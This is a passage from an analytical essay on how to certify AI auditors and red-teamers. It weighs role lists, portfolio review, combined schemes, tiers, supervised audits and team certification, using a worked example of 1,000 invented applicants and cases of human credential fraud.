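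US accountancy has compulsory exams and regulators that can impose large fines, but staff at EY still cheated. Minimum rules therefore don't prevent gaming, although they did give the SEC something to enforce. Faveri and colleagues also suggest a weaker version, in which a government requires assessments without saying what they must contain. That would let certifiers compete by offering easier assessments.

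Minimum rules can also be too strict about the wrong things. If the government required every certified auditor to have an existing credential, it would make one role list law, and the independent researcher in the earlier example would have no other certifier to try.

A better minimum would be to test the certifiers. A regulator could prepare 20 applications, half of them with serious weaknesses or false claims, send the same 20 to every certifier and publish how many of the 10 flawed ones each accepted. Preparing them at 30 hours each would take 600 hours, however many certifiers there were. The certifiers would have to agree to the test in advance. Some might learn to recognise the test applications, so the regulator would need new ones each year.

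### What gaming does to the invented example

In the invented example, 300 of 1,000 applicants are competent. Suppose gaming doubles the false acceptance rate under both rules, from 20% to 40% for the role list and from 10% to 20% for record review.

| | List before gaming | List after gaming | Review before gaming | Review after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants certified | 180 | 180 | 240 | 240 |
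| Other applicants certified | 140 | 280 | 70 | 140 |
| Certificates issued | 320 | 460 | 310 | 380 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 56% | 39% | 77% | 63% |

The comparison assumes that gaming doubles false acceptance under both rules, but none of the cases above shows how much it rises under either. It could rise more under a list, because a false job title can satisfy the list completely, while a bought paper is only part of the file that assessors review. It could rise more under review if assessors are too trusting or too friendly. But false acceptance under review would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before the people certified that way were as weak as those certified under the gamed list.

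Gaming can also change who applies. CBS News reports that the number of EB-1A petitions tripled between late 2021 and mid-2025, and that the market in bought credentials is growing. If 500 more incompetent applicants joined the 1,000 in the example, 50% of certificate holders would be competent under gamed review and 27% under the gamed list.

The damage can spread if the certifier recruits assessors from its certificate holders. If it reviews individual records and picks two holders at random, the chance that at least one is incompetent rises from about 40% before gaming to about 60% afterwards.

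A certifier that responds with stricter review may reject more competent applicants. Suppose it cuts false acceptance back to 10% but accepts only 60% of competent applicants. The competent share of holders recovers to 72%, but the certifier rejects 60 more competent people than it did before gaming began.

### What the countermeasures cost and miss

**Random checks.** Suppose the certifier picks 100 of the 1,000 files at random and spends ten hours on each, calling co-authors, award organisers and employers. These 1,000 hours add about 8% to the time needed for review but triple the time needed for the list. The certifier can also use the results to estimate how common fakes are. If the checks catch half of the fakes in the sample, finding six would suggest that about 12% of all files are fake.

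Random checks are a weak deterrent on their own because a cheat would face only a 5% risk of getting caught. If the certificate is worth $10,000, the penalty would have to exceed $190,000 for cheating to lose money on average. KPMG Netherlands' fine was less than $50,000 for each person involved, and a private certifier can't fine anyone on that scale. It would do better to combine random checks with a simple database of the awards, journals and referees in every file, so that a clerk could notice when seven applicants have the same obscure prize. Neither check would catch the 40 analysts with genuine but meaningless titles.

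**Signed employer statements** cost the certifier almost nothing. They are most useful if the employer has to state what the applicant did, since inventing a claim like "she planned and led three audits" is riskier than inventing a job title. The certifier can also ask for a second signature from someone outside the applicant's team. The Cyber Scheme's threat to strike off dishonest referees works only on those who hold a professional title. For other dishonest referees, a certifier could refuse their employer's statements for three years, though that would also punish the employer's honest staff. EY and KPMG Netherlands gave false information even to regulators with the power to fine them, so a signature shouldn't be the only evidence.

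The certifier can save **live questioning on submitted work** for applicants it would otherwise accept. With two assessors spending an hour on each applicant, questioning the 380 people who pass the gamed review would take 760 assessor-hours. It should expose many people who bought a paper or had AI write a report, because they won't know why the tests were designed that way.

Coaching can defeat a review of individual records. The US Justice Department described a scheme in which Armenians who wanted to enter the United States posed as traditional performers. The organisers obtained fraudulent performer certificates, staged photographs in folk costume and trained the applicants for their visa interviews. Officers might have learned more by asking applicants to perform than by asking about their careers. Assessors of red-teamers could likewise make a small change to an applicant's own test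 and ask her to run it while they watch.

There is evidence for asking every applicant the same questions, but those questions will leak. A sensible compromise is to ask all applicants for the same kinds of explanation about their own work, such as how they chose a sample size.

Under **assessor recusal**, an assessor with a tie to the applicant stands aside. This takes little paperwork, but in a small specialism the certifier may run out of assessors. Recusal also misses ties that nobody declares, and two assessors can get around it by passing each other's friends. The certifier can check for this by comparing each assessor's marks with those of colleagues who read the same files, but not if most files have only one reader.

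**Revocation.** The certifier can withdraw a certificate if it later discovers fraud, so cheats remain at risk after they pass. According to an immigration lawyer cited in Business Today (2025), USCIS is re-examining approved EB-1A petitions, and some holders now face revocation. But revocation doesn't help clients who have already relied on a cheat's audits. Investigations and appeals also cost money, and a certifier that revokes a certificate loses the renewal fees and has to admit its mistake.

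An applicant might withdraw as soon as a certifier starts asking questions and then apply to another one. Mehta and Chowdhary describe a 2026 US immigration decision confirming that USCIS can keep a finding of fraud on record after someone withdraws a petition. AI certifiers could do the same and share their findings, as long as applicants agreed to this when they applied and could contest a finding before anyone else saw it.

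## Schemes that combine a list with review

A certifier can combine a role list with portfolio review in two ways. It can offer review as an equivalence route, where assessors read the portfolios only of applicants who don't match the list. Or it can use the list as a filter, rejecting applicants who don't match it and reviewing the portfolios of the rest.

Both schemes have a published list and a panel of assessors, so a certifier could truthfully describe either as "listed experience plus individual review", but they treat applicants very differently. The independent researcher from the earlier example has no listed job title, so assessors would read her four reports only under an equivalence route. The person who held the right title for two years but only filled in templates would get a certificate automatically under that route, but would have to convince assessors under a filter.

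The EU's Code of Practice has an equivalence route, and APEX plans one. The EB-1A visa's two steps work as a filter.

### The 1,000 applicants under each combination

In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 300 are competent. The list accepts 60% of the competent applicants and 20% of the others, while review accepts 80% of the competent applicants and 10% of the others.

Under an equivalence route, the certifier first accepts the 180 competent people and 140 others who match the list. Of the remaining 680 people, 120 are competent. If all 680 ask for a review, assessors accept 96 of the 120 and 56 of the other 560. Under a filter, assessors read only the 320 files that match the list, and accept 144 of the 180 competent applicants and 14 of the 140 others.

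| | List only | Review only | Equivalence route | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent applicants certified | 180 | 240 | 276 | 144 |
| Other applicants certified | 140 | 70 | 196 | 14 |
| Certificates issued | 320 | 310 | 472 | 158 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 56% | 77% | 58% | 91% |
| Competent applicants rejected | 120 | 60 | 24 | 156 |
| Total mistakes | 260 | 130 | 220 | 170 |
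| Staff time in hours | 500 | 12,000 | 8,660 | 4,340 |

The equivalence route misses only 24 competent people, but its certificate holders are barely better on average than those certified from the list alone, because nobody reads the files of the 140 incompetent people who match the list. Under the filter, 91% of holders are competent, but the certifier turns away more than half of the competent applicants.

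Reviewing everyone produces the fewest mistakes in total. A combination therefore makes sense if the certifier can't afford 12,000 hours, or if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose certifying an incompetent auditor does k times as much harm as rejecting a competent one. The total harm is then:

- review only: 60 + 70k
- filter: 156 + 14k
- equivalence route: 24 + 196k

The filter saves 7,660 hours compared with reviewing everyone, and it does less harm if k is more than about 1.7. The equivalence route does less harm than reviewing everyone only if rejecting a competent person is at least 3.5 times as bad as certifying an incompetent one. That might be true for red-teamers who assist on projects that someone else signs off on, but it seems unlikely for auditors whose conclusions clients rely on.

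Adding an equivalence route is easier to justify for a certifier that already has a list. The route admits 96 competent people and 56 who are not, so it reduces total harm if k is below about 1.7.

The total of 8,660 hours also depends on everyone outside the list applying for review. Many wouldn't, especially if the certifier charged for review or published examples of failed records. If half of the 120 competent people applied but only a tenth of the 560 others, assessors would read 116 files and accept about 48 competent people and 6 others. The scheme would take 1,892 hours, and 61% of certificate holders would be competent. Certifying each extra competent person would take about 29 hours of review, compared with 85 if everyone applied.

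### If the list and the assessors make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the two rules err independently, meaning that matching the list doesn't change how likely assessors are to recognise a competent person or mistakenly accept an incompetent one.

This is probably too optimistic. An assessor may read a report more generously if she knows its author was a senior auditor at a large firm, the same role that qualified the author under the list. A misleading letter from an employer could also get an applicant past both checks.

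At the opposite extreme, the list and the assessors misjudge the same people as often as their acceptance rates allow. The assessors accept all 180 competent people who match the list, and the 70 incompetent people they accept all match it too.

| | Equivalence route, independent mistakes | Equivalence route, overlapping mistakes | Filter, independent mistakes | Filter, overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
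| Certificates issued | 472 | 380 | 158 | 250 |
| Share of holders who are competent | 58% | 63% | 91% | 72% |
| Competent applicants rejected | 24 | 60 | 156 | 120 |

The filter loses most of its advantage. Its 72% is below the 77% the certifier would get by reviewing everyone, because the list no longer removes any of the people who fool the assessors. The equivalence route now finds at most as many competent people as reviewing everyone would.

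A certifier can make overlap between the list and the review less likely by hiding job titles and employers from assessors until they have marked the reports. To measure the overlap, it could have assessors review 50 people who match the list and 50 who don't, without knowing which are which, and then compare how well the two groups do in later audits.

### Tiers, endorsements and limited roles

A certifier can offer levels between rejection and full certification. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme with several levels for people who audit the most capable AI systems. They call it accreditation, but for individuals it would be certification.

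All candidates would start with a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) and control (whether safeguards would hold even if it didn't). People without a certificate could still take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their certified staff and their quality management systems.

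Endorsements reduce false acceptance, because someone who is good at finding security flaws isn't also certified to judge biological risks. Limited roles reduce the harm from false rejection. The independent researcher could run tests under a certified lead auditor and build up a record, even if the certifier wrongly turned her down.

Brundage and colleagues discuss a weakness of the limited roles in connection with conflicts of interest. They suggest that someone who has recently left an AI company could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only, while the subcontractor does all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any rules, and that lead auditors could be required to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Such a requirement would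 give lead auditors a reason to check the work, but wouldn't ensure that they have the skill to do so.

The proposal describes what auditors should know, but not how they would prove it. A certifier would have to choose a method for each endorsement, and the better choice depends partly on the number of applicants. Suppose an exam takes 600 hours a year to write and maintain, plus two hours to mark for each candidate, while a portfolio review takes 12 hours per applicant. The exam takes less time overall only if more than 60 people apply each year. A certifier might therefore use exams for the basic certificate and for cybersecurity, but review individual records for biosecurity if only a dozen people apply.

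A narrow endorsement also helps whoever assigns the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit AI auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to audits.

Tiers already exist for people who build or manage AI systems. IST (2024), a UK professional body for technical staff, has a register with three levels, from technicians early in their careers to heads of groups. Each level covers the same five areas of competence, but the detailed requirements differ. A client can learn more from these levels than from PECB's grades, because those all share one exam.

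### A body that can take certificates away

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. It would set minimum standards for auditors, inspect their work, impose fines and revoke credentials. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

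Revocation lets a certifier remove people it should not have accepted. It also makes a lenient entry rule less risky, because the certifier could admit more people and remove those whose audits turned out to be poor. But removal can be slow. The PCAOB already had the power to revoke during the five years of cheating at KPMG's Dutch firm.

The paper predicts that such a body will take time to create because it needs new laws, and suggests that customers, investors and insurers put pressure on auditors in the meantime. It also recommends that more than one government be able to appoint and remove board members, and that a significant share of the board come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The paper has more than 40 authors, but a note on its first page says that authorship doesn't mean agreeing with every claim, so the paper isn't evidence of a consensus.

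### What practitioners think of certificates

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on 15 interviews with people who audit AI systems, evaluate models, write standards or provide training and certification. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology carried out the interviews between November 2024 and February 2025.

The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience managing risk, but that one person is unlikely to have deep expertise in all three. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend modular certificates with separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. They compare this with privacy certification, where someone can earn a general certificate and later add one in healthcare.

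Tracks would reduce false rejection, because an excellent tester wouldn't fail for knowing little law. They would also address a danger that Groves and colleagues describe, in which a person with a general certificate assumes she can assess a system in an unfamiliar field and wrongly declares it safe. But a client would have to find people from several tracks who can work together. A lawyer and a statistician may each be excellent and still misunderstand what the other means by a fair result.

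According to the study, a certificate could also become a sign of inexperience. Established auditors already have work and may see no reason to apply, so most certificate holders could be newcomers. For example, if 10 of 100 experienced auditors and 80 of 100 newcomers get certificates, 11% of certificate holders are experienced, compared with 82% of people without one.

An equivalence route could help, because experienced people who match the list can qualify after a half-hour check. A filter would make the problem worse by putting busy, well-known auditors through a 12-hour review they don't need. A certifier could also invite respected auditors to become assessors and certify them first, though it should still check their work.

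The study shows what practitioners worry about, but 15 interviews can't show how common these views are. Groves and colleagues infer the warning about inexperience from what interviewees told them, and didn't test how clients react to certificates. Some interviewees also had a stake in the answers. When asked who should certify auditors, many suggested their own organisation.

### Provisional certificates

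One interviewee suggested separate layers of certification for experienced practitioners and newcomers. The newcomers' layer would be much like the provisional certificate PECB already issues, which lets the holder do some of the work before gaining all the required experience.

A provisional certificate reduces false rejection, but its value depends on who gets it. For a certifier that uses a filter, people who don't match the list but would pass a review are a much better choice than people who match the list but fail the review. In this example, the assessors' opinion predicts competence better than job titles do, since 96 of the 152 people in the first group (63%) are competent, compared with 36 of the 162 in the second (22%).

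The main drawback of a provisional certificate is that it confuses clients. The certifier can limit this by stating on the certificate what the holder may do, for example "may test systems and draft findings, but may not sign an audit report". The certificate also needs an expiry date, perhaps after two years, or some holders will use it indefinitely.

If firms want only fully certified auditors, a newcomer also can't get the experience she needs to become one. A certifier that issues provisional certificates should therefore ensure that holders have enough places to do supervised work, or accept an alternative such as a long simulated audit.

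### Supervised first audits

In a supervised first audit, an experienced auditor watches the applicant do a real job and reports on how well she did it. This can reduce false acceptance, because the supervisor may notice that someone with an impressive file can't plan a test. It can also reduce false rejection, because a red-teamer whose best work is confidential can show her skill without revealing that work. The supervisor can see, too, whether she checks that the system is properly isolated before she attacks it, which the exams for red-teamers don't cover.

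Accreditation bodies already assess organisations in a similar way. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, used witnessed assessments in the UK, the US, China and India when it accredited its first seven organisations, including BSI, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The method should work fairly well for individuals, but a national body can send staff to seven organisations much more easily than a certifier can send supervisors to hundreds of people.

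Suppose the certifier in the example replaces file review with supervised audits for the 320 people who match its list. Supervisors pass 90% of the competent applicants and 10% of the others, and each audit takes 20 hours of a supervisor's time. The certifier issues 176 certificates, 92% of them to competent people, and the whole scheme takes 6,900 hours. This scheme certifies 18 more competent people than the filter that uses file review and takes 2,560 more hours, or about 142 hours for each additional competent person.

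That takes many hours, though they aren't all overhead, because the client gets an audit observed by an expert. A less time-consuming design would keep the file review and use supervised audits only when assessors disagree or an applicant is close to the pass mark. If that applied to 30% of the 320, supervision would add 1,920 hours.

People are still at their most careful when supervised. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes mixing test cases into evaluators' routine work where feasible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. The idea comes from proficiency testing in forensic laboratories. A certifier could prepare a chatbot with five known faults and have an employer assign it to the auditor like any other job, to see how the auditor normally works.

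Hidden tests suit short technical testing better than large audits, where they would be difficult to arrange because an auditor expects to meet the developer's staff and read months of records. The tests also need the employer's cooperation, and an employer that wants its staff to pass could warn them.

### Judging the team

The interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study preferred teams of specialists to generalists. A certifier could assess whether a team's members have the necessary skills between them, as Malta does with its systems auditors.

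This reduces false rejection because a team is more likely than one person to have every skill an audit needs. Suppose an audit needs four skills, and each auditor has a 60% chance of having each one, regardless of the others. One auditor then has about a 13% chance of having all four (0.6⁴). A team of three has a 93.6% chance of including someone with a particular skill (1 − 0.4³), and therefore about a 77% chance of covering all four (0.936⁴).

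But in many of these teams, only one person has a certain skill, so nobody else can check that person's work. If the certifier required at least two people with every skill, only about 18% of teams of three would pass, compared with 69% of teams of five. Assessing the team is therefore an easy way to reduce false rejection only if the certifier accepts that some work will go unchecked, or if teams are fairly large. Small organisations may not be able to afford larger teams.

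Team certification can also increase false acceptance. A weak auditor can go unnoticed among strong colleagues, then move to another firm and say that she belonged to a certified team. The certificate should therefore name the members and the skills each one supplied, and it should lapse if an essential member leaves.

Freelancers need partners under this approach. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both support letting specialists work together on an audit, with one lead auditor or organisation responsible for all of it. The independent researcher could provide the testing skill while a larger firm handled the legal questions. To persuade the firm to take her on, she would still need some evidence of her own ability.

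Some bodies have started to assess whole firms. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* accredits firms that test AI systems. Assessors compare firms' technical skills with published guidelines and consider whether the firms are financially sustainable, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). A firm's solvency has little to do with its ability to find faults in a chatbot. The programme charges no fees, which helps small firms. CREST has also launched an accreditation for providers that test the security of generative AI. It covers their expertise, methods and quality controls, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

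### Are these schemes too complicated?

Six endorsements allow 64 combinations, even before a certifier adds provisional certificates and team assessments. A company that wants an audit of its hiring tool is unlikely to study all of them. Complexity also adds costs, which are hardest on small providers. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* reports that the UK government had a similar worry about certifying the processes that AI auditors use, citing cybersecurity, where the time and cost of certification had deterred many firms.

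The client, though, only needs to know whether a particular person may lead a particular kind of audit, and a searchable public register could show that. The cost is harder to avoid, but a new certifier could limit it by starting with two endorsements and adding others when enough people asked for them.

### Would there be first- and second-class certificates?

Clients may trust people who enter through an equivalence route less than colleagues who matched the list. In the invented example, this would be a mistake, because 63% of the people admitted through review are competent, compared with 56% of those admitted through the list. The certifier should issue the same certificate to both groups and publish how well each group does in later quality checks.

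A separate title makes sense when the holder is allowed to do less, as with a provisional certificate. If two people are allowed to do the same work, clients will learn nothing from different titles except how each person qualified.

### Can the rules keep up?

Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An endorsement in testing chatbots could therefore become outdated within a few years, and a scheme with tiers, tracks and endorsements has more documents to revise than one with a single list.

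Kalkar and colleagues recommend introducing requirements in stages. The body that approves evaluation organisations would start by requiring what it can verify now, such as technical expertise and documented quality controls, and would require particular methods only after researchers have validated them. Their claim that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet is too strong, since ISACA, PECB and OffSec all issue certificates. However, the three differ widely in what they require a qualified person to have done.

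An equivalence route can also help keep the list current. Suppose 25 people apply for review after two years of testing AI agents, a job that isn't on the list, and assessors accept 20 of them. The certifier has some reason to add the job, though with so few cases the long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. It should also look at how those 20 people perform in their first audits, because the assessors may simply favor that background. Once the job is on the list, later applicants need half an hour of checking instead of 12 hours of review.

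The same records can show which entries to remove from the list. If people who qualified through a certain credential keep producing poor audits, the certifier should stop accepting that credential automatically and review each holder's record instead. Removing a credential will be harder than adding a job to the list, because the body that issues the credential will probably object.
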